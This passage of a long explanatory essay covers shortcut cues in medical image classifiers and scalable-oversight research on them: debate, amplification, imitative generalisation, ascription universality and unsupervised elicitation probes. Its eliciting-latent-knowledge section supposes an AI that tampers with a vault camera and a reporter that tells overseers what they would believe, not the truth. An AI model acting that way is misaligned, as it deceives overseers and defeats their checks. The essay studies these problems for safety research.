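log-odds(y | s, u) = log-odds(y | s) + log-odds(y | u) − log-odds(y).

The last term is 0 here because both labels are equally common, so the classifier adds up the evidence. The shadow contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for or against disease, and the trace contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. When they conflict, the trace outweighs the shadow by 1.21, so the best possible classifier always gives the answer that the trace indicates. The shadow affects only the classifier's confidence, and the classifier is right for 95% of patients, as often as if it had ignored the lungs.

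At a second hospital, where the scanner is unrelated to disease, the trace agrees with the label only half the time, so the same classifier is right for 50% of patients. A classifier that used only the shadow would be right for 85% at both hospitals. Relying on the trace therefore raises accuracy by 10 percentage points at the first hospital and lowers it by 35 at the second.

The outcome is different if the trace agreed with the label for only 70% of patients at the first hospital.

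| | Trace starts at 95% | Trace starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from the trace (1.73 from the shadow) | 2.94 | 0.85 |
| Cue that settles a conflict | Trace | Shadow |
| Accuracy at the first hospital | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy at the second hospital | 50% | 85% |
| Second hospital, cues agree: stated confidence and share right | 99.1%, 85% | 93.0%, 85% |
| Second hospital, cues conflict: stated confidence and share right | 77.0%, 15% | 70.8%, 85% |

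The weaker trace never changes an answer, but it makes the classifier's stated confidence wrong at the second hospital, which matters if people act on that confidence. Suppose doctors recheck every image on which the classifier is less than 80% confident. At the first hospital, they recheck 36% of the images and find 70% of the errors. At the second, they recheck half the images and find half the errors, which is no better than choosing images at random.

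All this describes an ideal classifier, and networks can do worse. Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely too heavily on cues that are easy to extract. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies a case in which the intended feature predicts the label for every training image, while a rival cue predicts it for most of them. An ideal classifier would gain nothing from the rival cue, but a network may still rely on it if it is easier to learn. The paper reports that networks are more robust to such cues when trained with a large learning rate, which changes the parameters more at each step.

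### When a cue does no harm

A cue does no harm if the network does not use it, because the network's answers then do not depend on how the cue is linked to the label. That can change when engineers retrain the last layer of a finished network on new data, as they often do, because the retrained layer can use any cue that the earlier layers encode.

If the network uses the cue, its accuracy does not suffer as long as the cue's link to the label is stable where people use the network. The link can weaken a little before another cue would give better accuracy. In the example, a classifier that uses the 95% trace is more accurate than one that uses the shadow until the trace's agreement with the label falls below 85%. If some patients come from hospitals where the trace is unrelated to the label, the classifier that uses the trace is still more accurate until those patients make up about 22%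 of the total.

A cue can be consistently linked to a disease and still be of no practical use. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so drains and the disease tend to occur together wherever doctors treat it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that a model relying on drains might miss pneumothorax in an emergency department, where the patients who need the diagnosis have not yet had a drain inserted.

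Finally, a cue may be harmless because the intended feature outweighs it, as with the 70% trace, but this has to be true in every image. If the shadow is so faint in one patient that it is only 60% reliable, its log-odds drop to 0.41 and even the 70% trace determines the answer. Harm also depends on how people use the probabilities. A screening programme might recall everyone with at least a 10% chance of disease. Patients with no shadow would then have a 29% chance if the 70% trace pointed to disease and a 7% chance if it did not, so the trace alone would determine which of them the programme recalled.

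Any of these conditions can hold on average and fail for a particular group. Suppose the trace is right for every patient in 90% of the population but for only half of the patients in the remaining 10%. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, and tests on the whole population will confirm that figure. In the smaller group, however, the classifier does no better than guessing, while the shadow would have given the right answer 85% of the time.

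In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect pneumothorax and tested it separately on patients with and without a chest drain, comparing both groups with the same healthy people. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. If, hypothetically, four in five of the patients with pneumothorax had drains, the overall AUC would be 0.90, which would not reveal the poorer performance on patients without drains.

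### Published criteria for harmful cues

Researchers draw the line between harmful and harmless cues in different places. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a cue harmful if it can make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures in ImageNet's training set clearly show a bird feeder, and several classifiers assign the label "hummingbird" to a photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird in it. Neuhaus and colleagues accept some uses of context, since people also use it to become more certain of what they see.

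They describe two forms of the problem. In a *class extension*, the classifier assigns a class to pictures that contain no object of that class, such as pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. Test accuracy may not reveal this, because the test set may contain no such pictures. A *shared feature* occurs in two classes but more often in one. For instance, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, and classifiers mistake many fountains for fireboats.

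Human inspectors found 322 harmful cues in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by examining visualisations of what one network had learned. For each of 100 of these cues, the team collected 75 real photographs that show the cue without the object. They used AUC to measure how well a classifier's probability for the class separates these photographs from genuine test images of it. An AUC of 1 would mean no reliance on the cue. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set averaged between 0.63 and 0.88. Training first on larger collections helped, but a modern network with 89.8% accuracy on ImageNet still reached only 0.92. These scores are useful for comparing classifiers, but they don't measure how common the errors are, because the team kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong.

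The same researchers also subtracted the cues' contribution from a network's answers. For the network they had inspected, the AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points. They regard part of this loss as a good sign because cropping had removed the object from some test images of balance beams and hockey pucks. The network could have been right about those images only by using the surroundings, but such answers still count as correct in a standard accuracy score.

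This criterion is demanding because it tests the model when the intended feature is missing. Even the 70% trace in the worked example could fail it, since there would be no shadow to outweigh the trace. The search also depended on inspectors looking at the visualisations and recognising an object that did not belong to the class, so it is good for finding feeders and water jets but not cues that nobody can describe.

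Murali and colleagues instead judge a cue by how easily a model learns it. They call a cue harmful to a particular model if breaking its link to the label in the training data would make the task harder for that model. They measure difficulty by *prediction depth*, the number of layers an image passes through before a nearest-neighbour classifier's answer stops changing. Networks tend to learn easy features early in training and in their early layers, so images containing a harmful cue should have an unusually low prediction depth.

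The main test used pairs of pictures, one above the other. Each picture predicted the label perfectly during training, and the lower one was the intended feature. In one version, the lower picture showed a coat or a dress, with a prediction depth of 3.9. When the upper picture showed an aeroplane or a car, which is harder (6.8), the network still scored 99.0% after the experimenters blanked out the upper half. When the upper picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier (2.2), accuracy fell to 50.8%, about chance. A second pair of comparisons gave 98.3% with the harder upper picture and 50.5% with the easier one. A third was less clear-cut, at 99.5% and 68.8%, and the 68.8% result varied widely between runs.

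The experiment is good evidence that ease of learning determines which of two equally reliable cues a network uses. It is weaker evidence about how ease trades off against reliability, because both cues predicted the label perfectly in training. It also does not show that the easier cue is harmful in any particular setting. Murali and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that loses its link to the label in the test data, so their definition already assumes the instability that causes the harm.

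Eastwood and colleagues start from stability. A cue is *stable* if the probability of the label given the cue is the same in every environment, such as every hospital, and *unstable* otherwise. Earlier methods tried to discard unstable cues. Eastwood and colleagues prove that a classifier can use one safely in a new environment, without any labels from there, under three conditions:

- It also has a stable cue.
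- The stable cue still says something about the label in the new environment.
- The two cues are independent given the label.

The classifier first uses the stable cue to give the new images provisional labels. It then examines how the unstable cue relates to those labels and corrects for their errors:

P(y | u) = (P(ŷ | u) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ŷ is the provisional label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are its accuracies for healthy and sick patients. In the worked example, both are 0.85 if the provisional label is simply the one that the shadow indicates. Suppose that at a third hospital the shadow points to disease in only 22% of the patients whose trace points to disease. The formula gives (0.22 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.10. The trace is now wrong nine times out of ten, so the classifier can read it in reverse and be right for 90% of patients.

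Eastwood and colleagues tested their method on artificial data of this kind. The stable cue agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while the unstable cue agreed 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test. Ordinary training led to 9.9% accuracy, a method that kept only the stable cue reached 74.9%, and their method reached 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. Gains on real pictures were smaller. Accuracy on sketches, after training on other styles of picture, rose from 65.4% to 71.8%, and on one medical data set all the methods did about equally well.

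This method does not require anyone to see or describe the unstable cue, so it is especially useful when people cannot put the cue into words. But the training data must come from environments where the cue's link to the label differs. If the link is the same in all of them, nothing in the data distinguishes the cue from a stable one.

### Models that did badly at new hospitals

The pneumonia model that recognised hospitals is the best-known case of an unstable link. Zech and colleagues trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two sources together and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The model scored 0.805 on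 Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. The metal token in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. On average, 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

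It is less clear that the hospital cue made the model worse in Indiana. The model's AUC there was higher than that of networks trained only on Mount Sinai images (0.756) or only on NIH images (0.725), but Indiana had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so all these figures are imprecise. The cue did inflate the score during development, and a hospital that trusted this score would discover the problem only by checking the model's answers against its own diagnoses.

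A controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues comes closer to showing harm. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in each set. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The margins of error on the two Indiana figures overlap, but all four unbalanced training sets led to lower AUCs there than the balanced one.

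The risk remains even when a model is built for one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were inverted, with air appearing white. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

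*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, indicates that poor results at new sites remain a problem. Most models still detected over 85% of sick patients, but specificity, the share of healthy people a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24%. Differences in patients and equipment can cause such losses even without a shortcut.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a nearly worst-case arrangement that was common in early COVID-19 detectors. Developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt one of these detectors using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative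 ones from the NIH. On X-rays from Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. Using simpler networks did not help, nor did counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To test whether the model used the left-or-right markers, researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Both effects were significantly larger than those of swapping random patches.

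The case also shows why success at a new hospital is weak reassurance. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and the difference was much the same in the American and Spanish collections, so a model could rely on positioning and still pass a test at a new hospital. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, and sex may correlate with infection. If a model used sex as a cue, a doctor who already takes it into account would count it twice. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from signs of the disease. Their results support a weaker claim, that half of the performance did not transfer and an unknown part of the rest may depend on similar cues.

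Later work suggests that collecting images carefully helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that sharpness and contrast were enough to predict the label in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test covered only those two cues, so the curated collections may contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

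### Errors that fall on one group

Knopp and colleagues also trained networks on groups in which artery disease was more common in men, always with equal numbers of men and women and of sick and healthy people. In the most extreme group, every sick person was a man and every healthy person was a woman. Networks trained on that group had an AUC 0.21 lower on a test group in which the disease was equally common in both sexes than on one with the same imbalance as in training. As the imbalance in training grew, the networks tended to miss the disease more often in women relative to men.

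The experiment changed only how the disease was distributed between the sexes, so it is good evidence that this distribution caused the effect. It does not reliably show how large the effect would be in a clinic, because each network learned from only 48 people, the test pool had only 40, and no real clinic has only sick men and healthy women.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar harm at a realistic scale. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston for four diagnostic tasks and compared how often the networks wrongly cleared sick patients in different groups. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was as large as 30%.

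Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise an X-ray with no abnormality, and 0.59 for sex when the task was to detect pneumothorax. These correlations make it more likely that the networks used the attribute, but do not prove it, because the training settings that strengthened the encoding could have widened the gaps in some other way.

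Several training methods, including rebalancing the groups and removing information about them from the network, narrowed the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy. In some tasks, however, the reliability of the network's predicted probabilities then differed more between groups.

The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston had larger ones at the new hospitals. In three others, the relationship was only weakly positive. A correction that suits one hospital's patients can evidently be wrong for another's. Still, Lotter's adjustment for X-ray settings shows that removing a difference in how images were taken can reduce underdiagnosis.

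The networks that encoded the least about age, sex and race were often the fairest at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest considering encoding when choosing a model, since developers can measure it before they have any data from the hospital that will use the model. Encoding is only a rough guide, as Stojnić and colleagues' results for camera traces suggest, but low encoding still limits what can go wrong, because a network cannot use information it does not encode.

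## Questions people can answer, and what goes wrong beyond them

Researchers could measure the harm in these cases because they could compare the models' answers with correct ones. Yang and colleagues, for example, knew which patients were sick and could count how many of them a network wrongly classified as healthy. Where people cannot establish the right answer, the same mistakes can go unnoticed.

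An *answerable question* is one whose answer people can establish without relying on the model. The *overseer* is the person, or the person with AI assistants, who judges whether the model's answers are right. The argument for worrying about cues that nobody can describe runs as follows:

1. Developers can label training examples only for answerable questions.
2. An unverbalisable cue helps to predict those labels.
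3. Training favours networks that use the cue.
4. On questions that people cannot answer, the cue may no longer go with the right answer.
5. If so, the model makes mistakes on those questions and the overseer does not notice.

### What counts as answerable

A question can be answerable even if nobody can answer it by looking at the image. Ophthalmologists without special training could only guess a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but patient records gave the answer for every photograph.

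Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, starts from the premise that developers can train a model only on questions people can answer, then lists exceptions. People may be able to recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person could not control directly but can easily judge. Barnes adds that people may be able to recognise a good explanation of a good answer with help from AI assistants, and that they can run experiments. She still expects these exceptions to miss some of what a model may have learned.

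A biopsy is an experiment of this kind. A doctor may be unable to tell from a scan whether a faint shadow is cancer, but can find out from a tissue sample a week later, and the developers can add the result to the next training set. This is a good reply for much of medical imaging, but its main weakness is that doctors do not biopsy everyone.

Suppose a model screens 50,000 people and flags 1,000, and biopsies find cancer in 300 of those. Another 100 people have a cancer that the model missed, but nobody biopsies them, so the biopsy results contain 700 false alarms and no misses. Epidemiologists call this *verification bias*. Even 1,000 biopsies on randomly chosen people whom the model had cleared would find only about two of the missed cancers. If the model relies on a cue that fails for one group of patients, most of the misses may be in that group, and retraining on the biopsy results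 would not correct the problem.

The bias shrinks over time, because many of the missed cancers will eventually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening. But a label that arrives after five years may come too late to help the patient, and may evaluate a model that the hospital no longer uses. Treatment can also hide whether a prediction was wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will get worse and the patient recovers after treatment, the patient might still have got worse without it.

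Random checks help when people can find the answers, but only with a lot of work. If a careful investigation of 300 randomly chosen cases finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. Some questions can't be investigated, or can be tested only by acting on the model's advice and seeing whether disaster follows. So the first step of the argument is much weaker for medical images than for an AI system that proposes plans too complicated for people to follow.

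### Why training favours the cue

Earlier experiments support the second and third steps of the argument, at least for cues that add information or are easier to learn than the intended feature. When the labels come from human judgement, training may also favour a rule that predicts that judgement. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose result looks best to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must in some sense represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

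The obvious method is to train a second part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in simple situations where people know the answer. Two quite different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts what the system represents about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The person is right on the training questions, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. If the people labeling the training examples make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

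Christiano and colleagues describe this as a possible failure and do not claim to know which reporter would result from training. Similarly, a network trained on radiologists' reports could learn either to detect a disease or to predict what a radiologist would write. The difference would matter most for signs that radiologists cannot see.

An overseer who learns that a classifier recognises huskies by the snow can reject that rule as absurd without further labels, even if they have never seen a husky on grass. But they need a description of the cue to do this, so they cannot reject a rule this way when it relies on a cue that people cannot put into words.

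### When the link breaks

Questions that people cannot answer differ systematically from the ones they can. A doctor may be unable to read an X-ray because the shadow in the lung is faint, and a faint shadow also gives the network less information. In the worked example, the network relied on the 70% reliable trace when the shadow was only 60% reliable. A network can therefore answer correctly from the shadow on clear images and switch to the trace on the images that doctors cannot check. Switching raises accuracy on those images from 60% to 70% if the trace is still 70% reliable there, but lowers it to 50% if the trace is no better than chance.

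A cue can still predict the correct answer in new cases. The differences between men's and women's retinal vessels also appeared in new patients, as one would expect of a difference in anatomy. People who know what causes a cue can judge whether that cause is still present in the harder cases, but when the cue is unknown, they can only go by how well it has predicted the answer so far.

The imaginary vault is more dangerous than a diagnostic classifier in this respect. Its planner searches through many sequences of actions for one whose result looks good, so it tends to find cases where the result looks good but is not. A classifier does not choose its patients, so nothing steers it towards the X-rays on which its cue misleads, although the hospital's patients may happen to include many of them.

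Overseers may also notice some errors without knowing the right answers. If a model classifies a patient as sick from one X-ray and healthy from another taken a minute later, at least one of its answers is wrong. But a trace left by the scanner would be the same in both images, so a model that relied on it could give the same wrong answer both times.

### Reducing a picture to single pixels

A more ambitious response is to help people answer questions they currently can't. In *amplification*, a method Christiano proposed, the overseer splits a hard question into easier ones and passes them to assistants. Christiano worried that a manipulative input might corrupt an assistant, so he considered limiting each assistant to a small set of possible inputs. He guessed that a set of 100 million would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ would probably not be. These limits correspond to images of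 about 6 and 24 pixels in 16 shades of grey, so no assistant could recognise a cat just by looking at a photograph.

In 2018 Christiano argued that such an overseer could still classify images. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge who cannot see the picture. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. If challenged, that debater makes a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims become simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that assistants could follow the same chain of claims in reverse to classify the image.

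Irving and colleagues developed the idea into a general method for training AI systems. Two systems debate a question, a person decides which one gave more true and useful information, and each system learns to win. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

One experiment tested debate without words on handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two programs, one honest and one dishonest, each named a digit and took turns revealing real pixels from the image to the judge. With six pixels, the honest program won for 88.9% of the images, whereas the judge was right for 59.4% when the pixels were random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to one digit, the honest program's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

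Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a more recent version of the experiment, also compares debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for one answer. Each method gets the same number of image sections to reveal.

A more important limitation here is that the judge had already learned from labelled examples what the digits look like, so the debate only supplied missing pixels that the judge knew how to interpret. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account of the work, reports that honest players also tended to win informal games about cats and dogs, but the judge already knew what those animals look like. It adds that debate is not intended to solve distribution shift, so even a successful debate during training would not guarantee good answers on unfamiliar images.

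Wei Dai, who discussed amplification with Christiano at length, objected that the pixel game works only for categories whose differences the overseer explicitly understands. His example was photographs of two people who look alike. Others can reliably tell the two apart by subtle differences in their features, but cannot explain from memory what those differences are.

In Dai's example, the debaters could agree on the value of every pixel and the judge could still be unable to say whose face it was. A debater can reduce a claim about an ear to claims about edges, and those to claims about pixels. A debater can do the same with "This is Anna and not her sister" only if someone can state what distinguishes Anna's face. The sisters may well differ in a measurable way that a patient investigator could find, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for chicks. But if the difference combines thousands of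 small measurements, the chain of claims may be too long for any judge to follow.

An overseer who knows the sisters could solve the problem by looking at the whole photograph, but that would remove the restriction that was supposed to protect the overseer from manipulation. Looking at the whole image also fails for cues that people cannot see, since a radiologist looking at a whole X-ray still cannot find the race signal.

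Debaters could instead argue from labelled examples. One might claim that a certain ratio of distances is above 0.4 in 95% of Anna's photographs but only 10% of her sister's, and the judge could check a few of the measurements. The judge could accept even a meaningless pattern of pixels on such evidence. But this would show only that the cue works on labelled images, which nobody disputed. The overseer would still not know whether it works on unlabelled ones.

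### Instructions that a person could follow

Barnes instead has people decide how to extend what a model has learned from labelled images to unlabelled ones. Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs, D, in which every husky stands on snow, and an unlabelled set, D′, in which some huskies stand on grass. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and the rule "many white pixels in the lower half mean a husky" both fit D. Nothing in particular would make a network learn the first rule rather than the second, but people favour the first because they know that a breed's name refers to the dog and not to the ground.

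*Imitative generalisation* uses this human judgement to choose between rules. It searches for a set of written instructions, z, with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that people give to label y for image x when they follow the instructions, and the sum runs over all the labelled images in D. The procedure has five steps:

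1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
2. People judge how well labels fit images if the instructions are correct, and a model learns to imitate those judgements too.
3. An optimiser uses the two models to search for the best instructions, while people keep supplying new judgements about the instructions that it is considering.
4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of images from D′.
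5. A final model learns from these new labels and classifies the rest of D′.

Every model in this scheme works on data like its training data. People generalise from snow to grass when they apply the instructions, so someone who has read about large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs can recognise one on a lawn.

These invented figures show how the formula works. Suppose people give the wolf-like rule a prior probability of one in a thousand and the snow rule one in a million. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −13.8, so if both rules fit the 1,000 labelled photographs equally well, the wolf-like rule scores 6.9 higher. But suppose people who follow the snow rule give the correct label an average probability of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the wolf-like rule, perhaps because some huskies are hard to recognise from behind. Over 1,000 photographs the snow rule then gains about 11, more than enough to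 make up the 6.9 difference. With enough data, a slightly more accurate shortcut can therefore beat a sensible rule, much as in Marty and colleagues' account of ordinary training.

The text version should still exclude most cues that people cannot put into words. A person who reads the instructions cannot use a cue that the instructions fail to convey, so the cue cannot improve the score. But people also lose whatever accuracy the cue would have provided. That loss could be large, judging by how much worse people were than the best network at telling sex from retinal photographs, even after a lesson.

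Barnes acknowledges that explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and that looking for features described in words may not work as well as unconscious pattern recognition. Writing down everything a vision model knows would take an extremely long text. She also doubts that people could follow instructions about a subject such as protein folding, for which they have no natural visual skill. Because of these and other open questions, she calls the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

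Barnes proposes instead to replace the text with a neural network whose parts have written notes, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". People could then use the network's ability to detect ears without having to describe an ear pixel by pixel. But a note may be false and still fit the labelled photographs as well as the correct one, as it would if the snow detector were called a "husky detector". Barnes hopes that people would find this label implausible when they saw that snow alone, without ears or a tail, could activate the supposed husky detector. They could see this only if the snow detector itself had the right note, and it is unclear what the right note would be for a faint pattern without a name.

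### An overseer who knows what the model knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) describes what an overseer would need to avoid the problem altogether. He calls a question-answering system *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any simpler computation it might have to oversee. In amplification and debate, that system would be a team of people with AI assistants.

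"Better informed" has a precise, though preliminary, meaning. Let E₁ be the overseer's estimates, E₂ the model's estimates and E those of an outside observer. The overseer *dominates* the model, from the observer's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. In words, an observer who learns what both of them think will go with the overseer every time, because the model's opinion adds nothing.

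In one of Christiano's examples, a computation starts with labelled images, searches for a simple program that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new image. The program may respond to a curve that is common in pictures of dogs. Christiano is willing to say that the computation then "believes" that the new image contains such a curve. Since the program has worked on many images, an observer has reason to trust it even without understanding how it works. The overseer therefore has to understand everything that the program's rules of thumb imply about the subject.

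The example with two hospitals shows how demanding universality is. Suppose the shadow on an X-ray suggests health and the scanner trace suggests disease. At the first hospital, the model estimates a 77% chance of disease, while an overseer who can see only the shadow estimates 15%. An observer who knows how the model performs at this hospital would accept the model's estimate, so the overseer is not universal. At the second hospital, where the trace is unrelated to disease, 15% is the right estimate. A universal overseer would have to know what the trace indicates at the first hospital and enough about its origin to disregard it at the second.

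Christiano allows the overseer's language to include arbitrarily large compound terms, so in principle the overseer could describe a cue even if that took thousands of clauses. But the overseer must also be only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees, which limits how long it could spend on such a description.

He accepts a version of Dai's point. Limiting what people see removes know-how they can use only on large inputs, such as whole photographs, and strictly speaking this violates universality. He thinks a restricted overseer is probably still good enough for safety but calls the matter subtle. He also discusses practical versions in which debaters train together with the model and can cite its training images, or in which the overseer uses tools to examine the model's internals. He thinks none of them is plausibly universal without some further mechanism. *Nuances with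 ascription universality* warns that even fully understanding a finished model might not be enough if its training process remained opaque.

### Probes that find something other than truth

Universality is a standard that does not come with a method for meeting it. Researchers have also tried to read the right answer directly from a model's internal activations, hoping it is there even when people cannot supply it. Recent experiments on language models test whether such methods find the truth or some other prominent feature.

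*Unsupervised elicitation* aims to get correct answers from a model without using any correct labels. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* trains a model on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, tested several methods of both kinds. They used questions with known answers but withheld the answers until the final test.

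One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, makes two versions of a claim, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". It looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. The truth of a claim should produce this pattern, because a claim and its denial cannot both be true. But many other properties produce it too. If liberals would agree with a claim, they would disagree with its denial, so the search may find a direction that tracks political leaning instead.

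In one experiment, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The experimenters added a feature unrelated to correctness to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the feature was a remark that a character agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model, meaning roughly that it stands out more in the activations.

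Features that occurred naturally in the data caused more trouble. For a set of political statements, the researchers asked in some runs whether each statement was factually correct and in others what its political leaning was. Even when they asked about correctness, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. The only exceptions combined many probes, and those failed on a set of online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave answers that matched whether it was toxic about as closely, or more closely.

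The methods also did not indicate when a question had no factual answer. After training on a mix of mathematics and political value judgements, they were about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that one method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), shows the opposite difficulty, which is that a method without labels can find only what already stands out to the model. The researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. As they expected, their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected quality with the sun.

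These experiments make the worry behind the human simulator more concrete, although they do not show that any model simulates its overseers. They are limited as evidence about images because they tested only two language models from 2024 and left out some methods, including those that retrain the whole model. The misleading features also had names, so the experimenters knew what to look for. If the misleading feature were a visual cue that people could not put into words, a probe could fail in the same way and nobody would know which comparison to make. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because people most need these methods where they have no answers to check them against.

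### Testing for harm without describing the cue

Answerable questions can also help people decide whether a cue matters. A hospital can test whether a diagnostic network's error rates differ between Black and White patients without knowing how the network detects race in an X-ray. The test requires the patients' self-reported race, reliable diagnoses, and enough patients to compare the rates.

Having too few patients can make the comparison inconclusive. Suppose a network misses 20% of sick patients in one group and 30% in another. With 100 sick patients from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 400 from each group, the standard error is about 3 points, and the gap is hard to dismiss as chance. Bias in the diagnoses also biases the comparison. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, and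 the hospital uses their reports as the correct answers, a network that copies their omissions will appear fair.

A difference in error rates shows that one group gets worse answers, which may be reason enough to stop using the network. It does not prove that the network uses race, because the groups may differ in age, illness or X-ray settings. The test also covers only cases with an established diagnosis, so it would miss a network that treats the groups equally on those cases but unequally on X-rays that doctors cannot interpret.

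A network may rely on a faint pattern that is unrelated to race, sex, hospital or anything else people care about. If that pattern stays linked to the label, it is hard to say who is harmed. In 2021 Christiano tentatively made a more general argument, that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. This assumes that people's AI assistants are otherwise as capable as the system in question. A missed cancer is such a consequence, even if nobody can describe the pixel pattern that caused it.

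This makes it reasonable not to investigate every strange cue in a model, but it is weaker as a guarantee against harm, because people can test only for harms they think of and have the records to measure. A network that relies on a trace left by the scanner might fail for one small group of patients, yet it would pass a comparison by race if that group were equally common among patients of every race. A hospital would discover the failure only if it had recorded what set those patients apart, such as the referring clinic or the scanner's software version.

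## Testing for a cue whose source can be named

Once a hospital has recorded the attribute behind a cue, it can test whether a network relies on that attribute without describing the pattern left in the images. The attribute may describe the patient, like sex or race, or the hospital's routine. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied a case in which the scanner model strongly predicted whether an X-ray was labeled "fracture".

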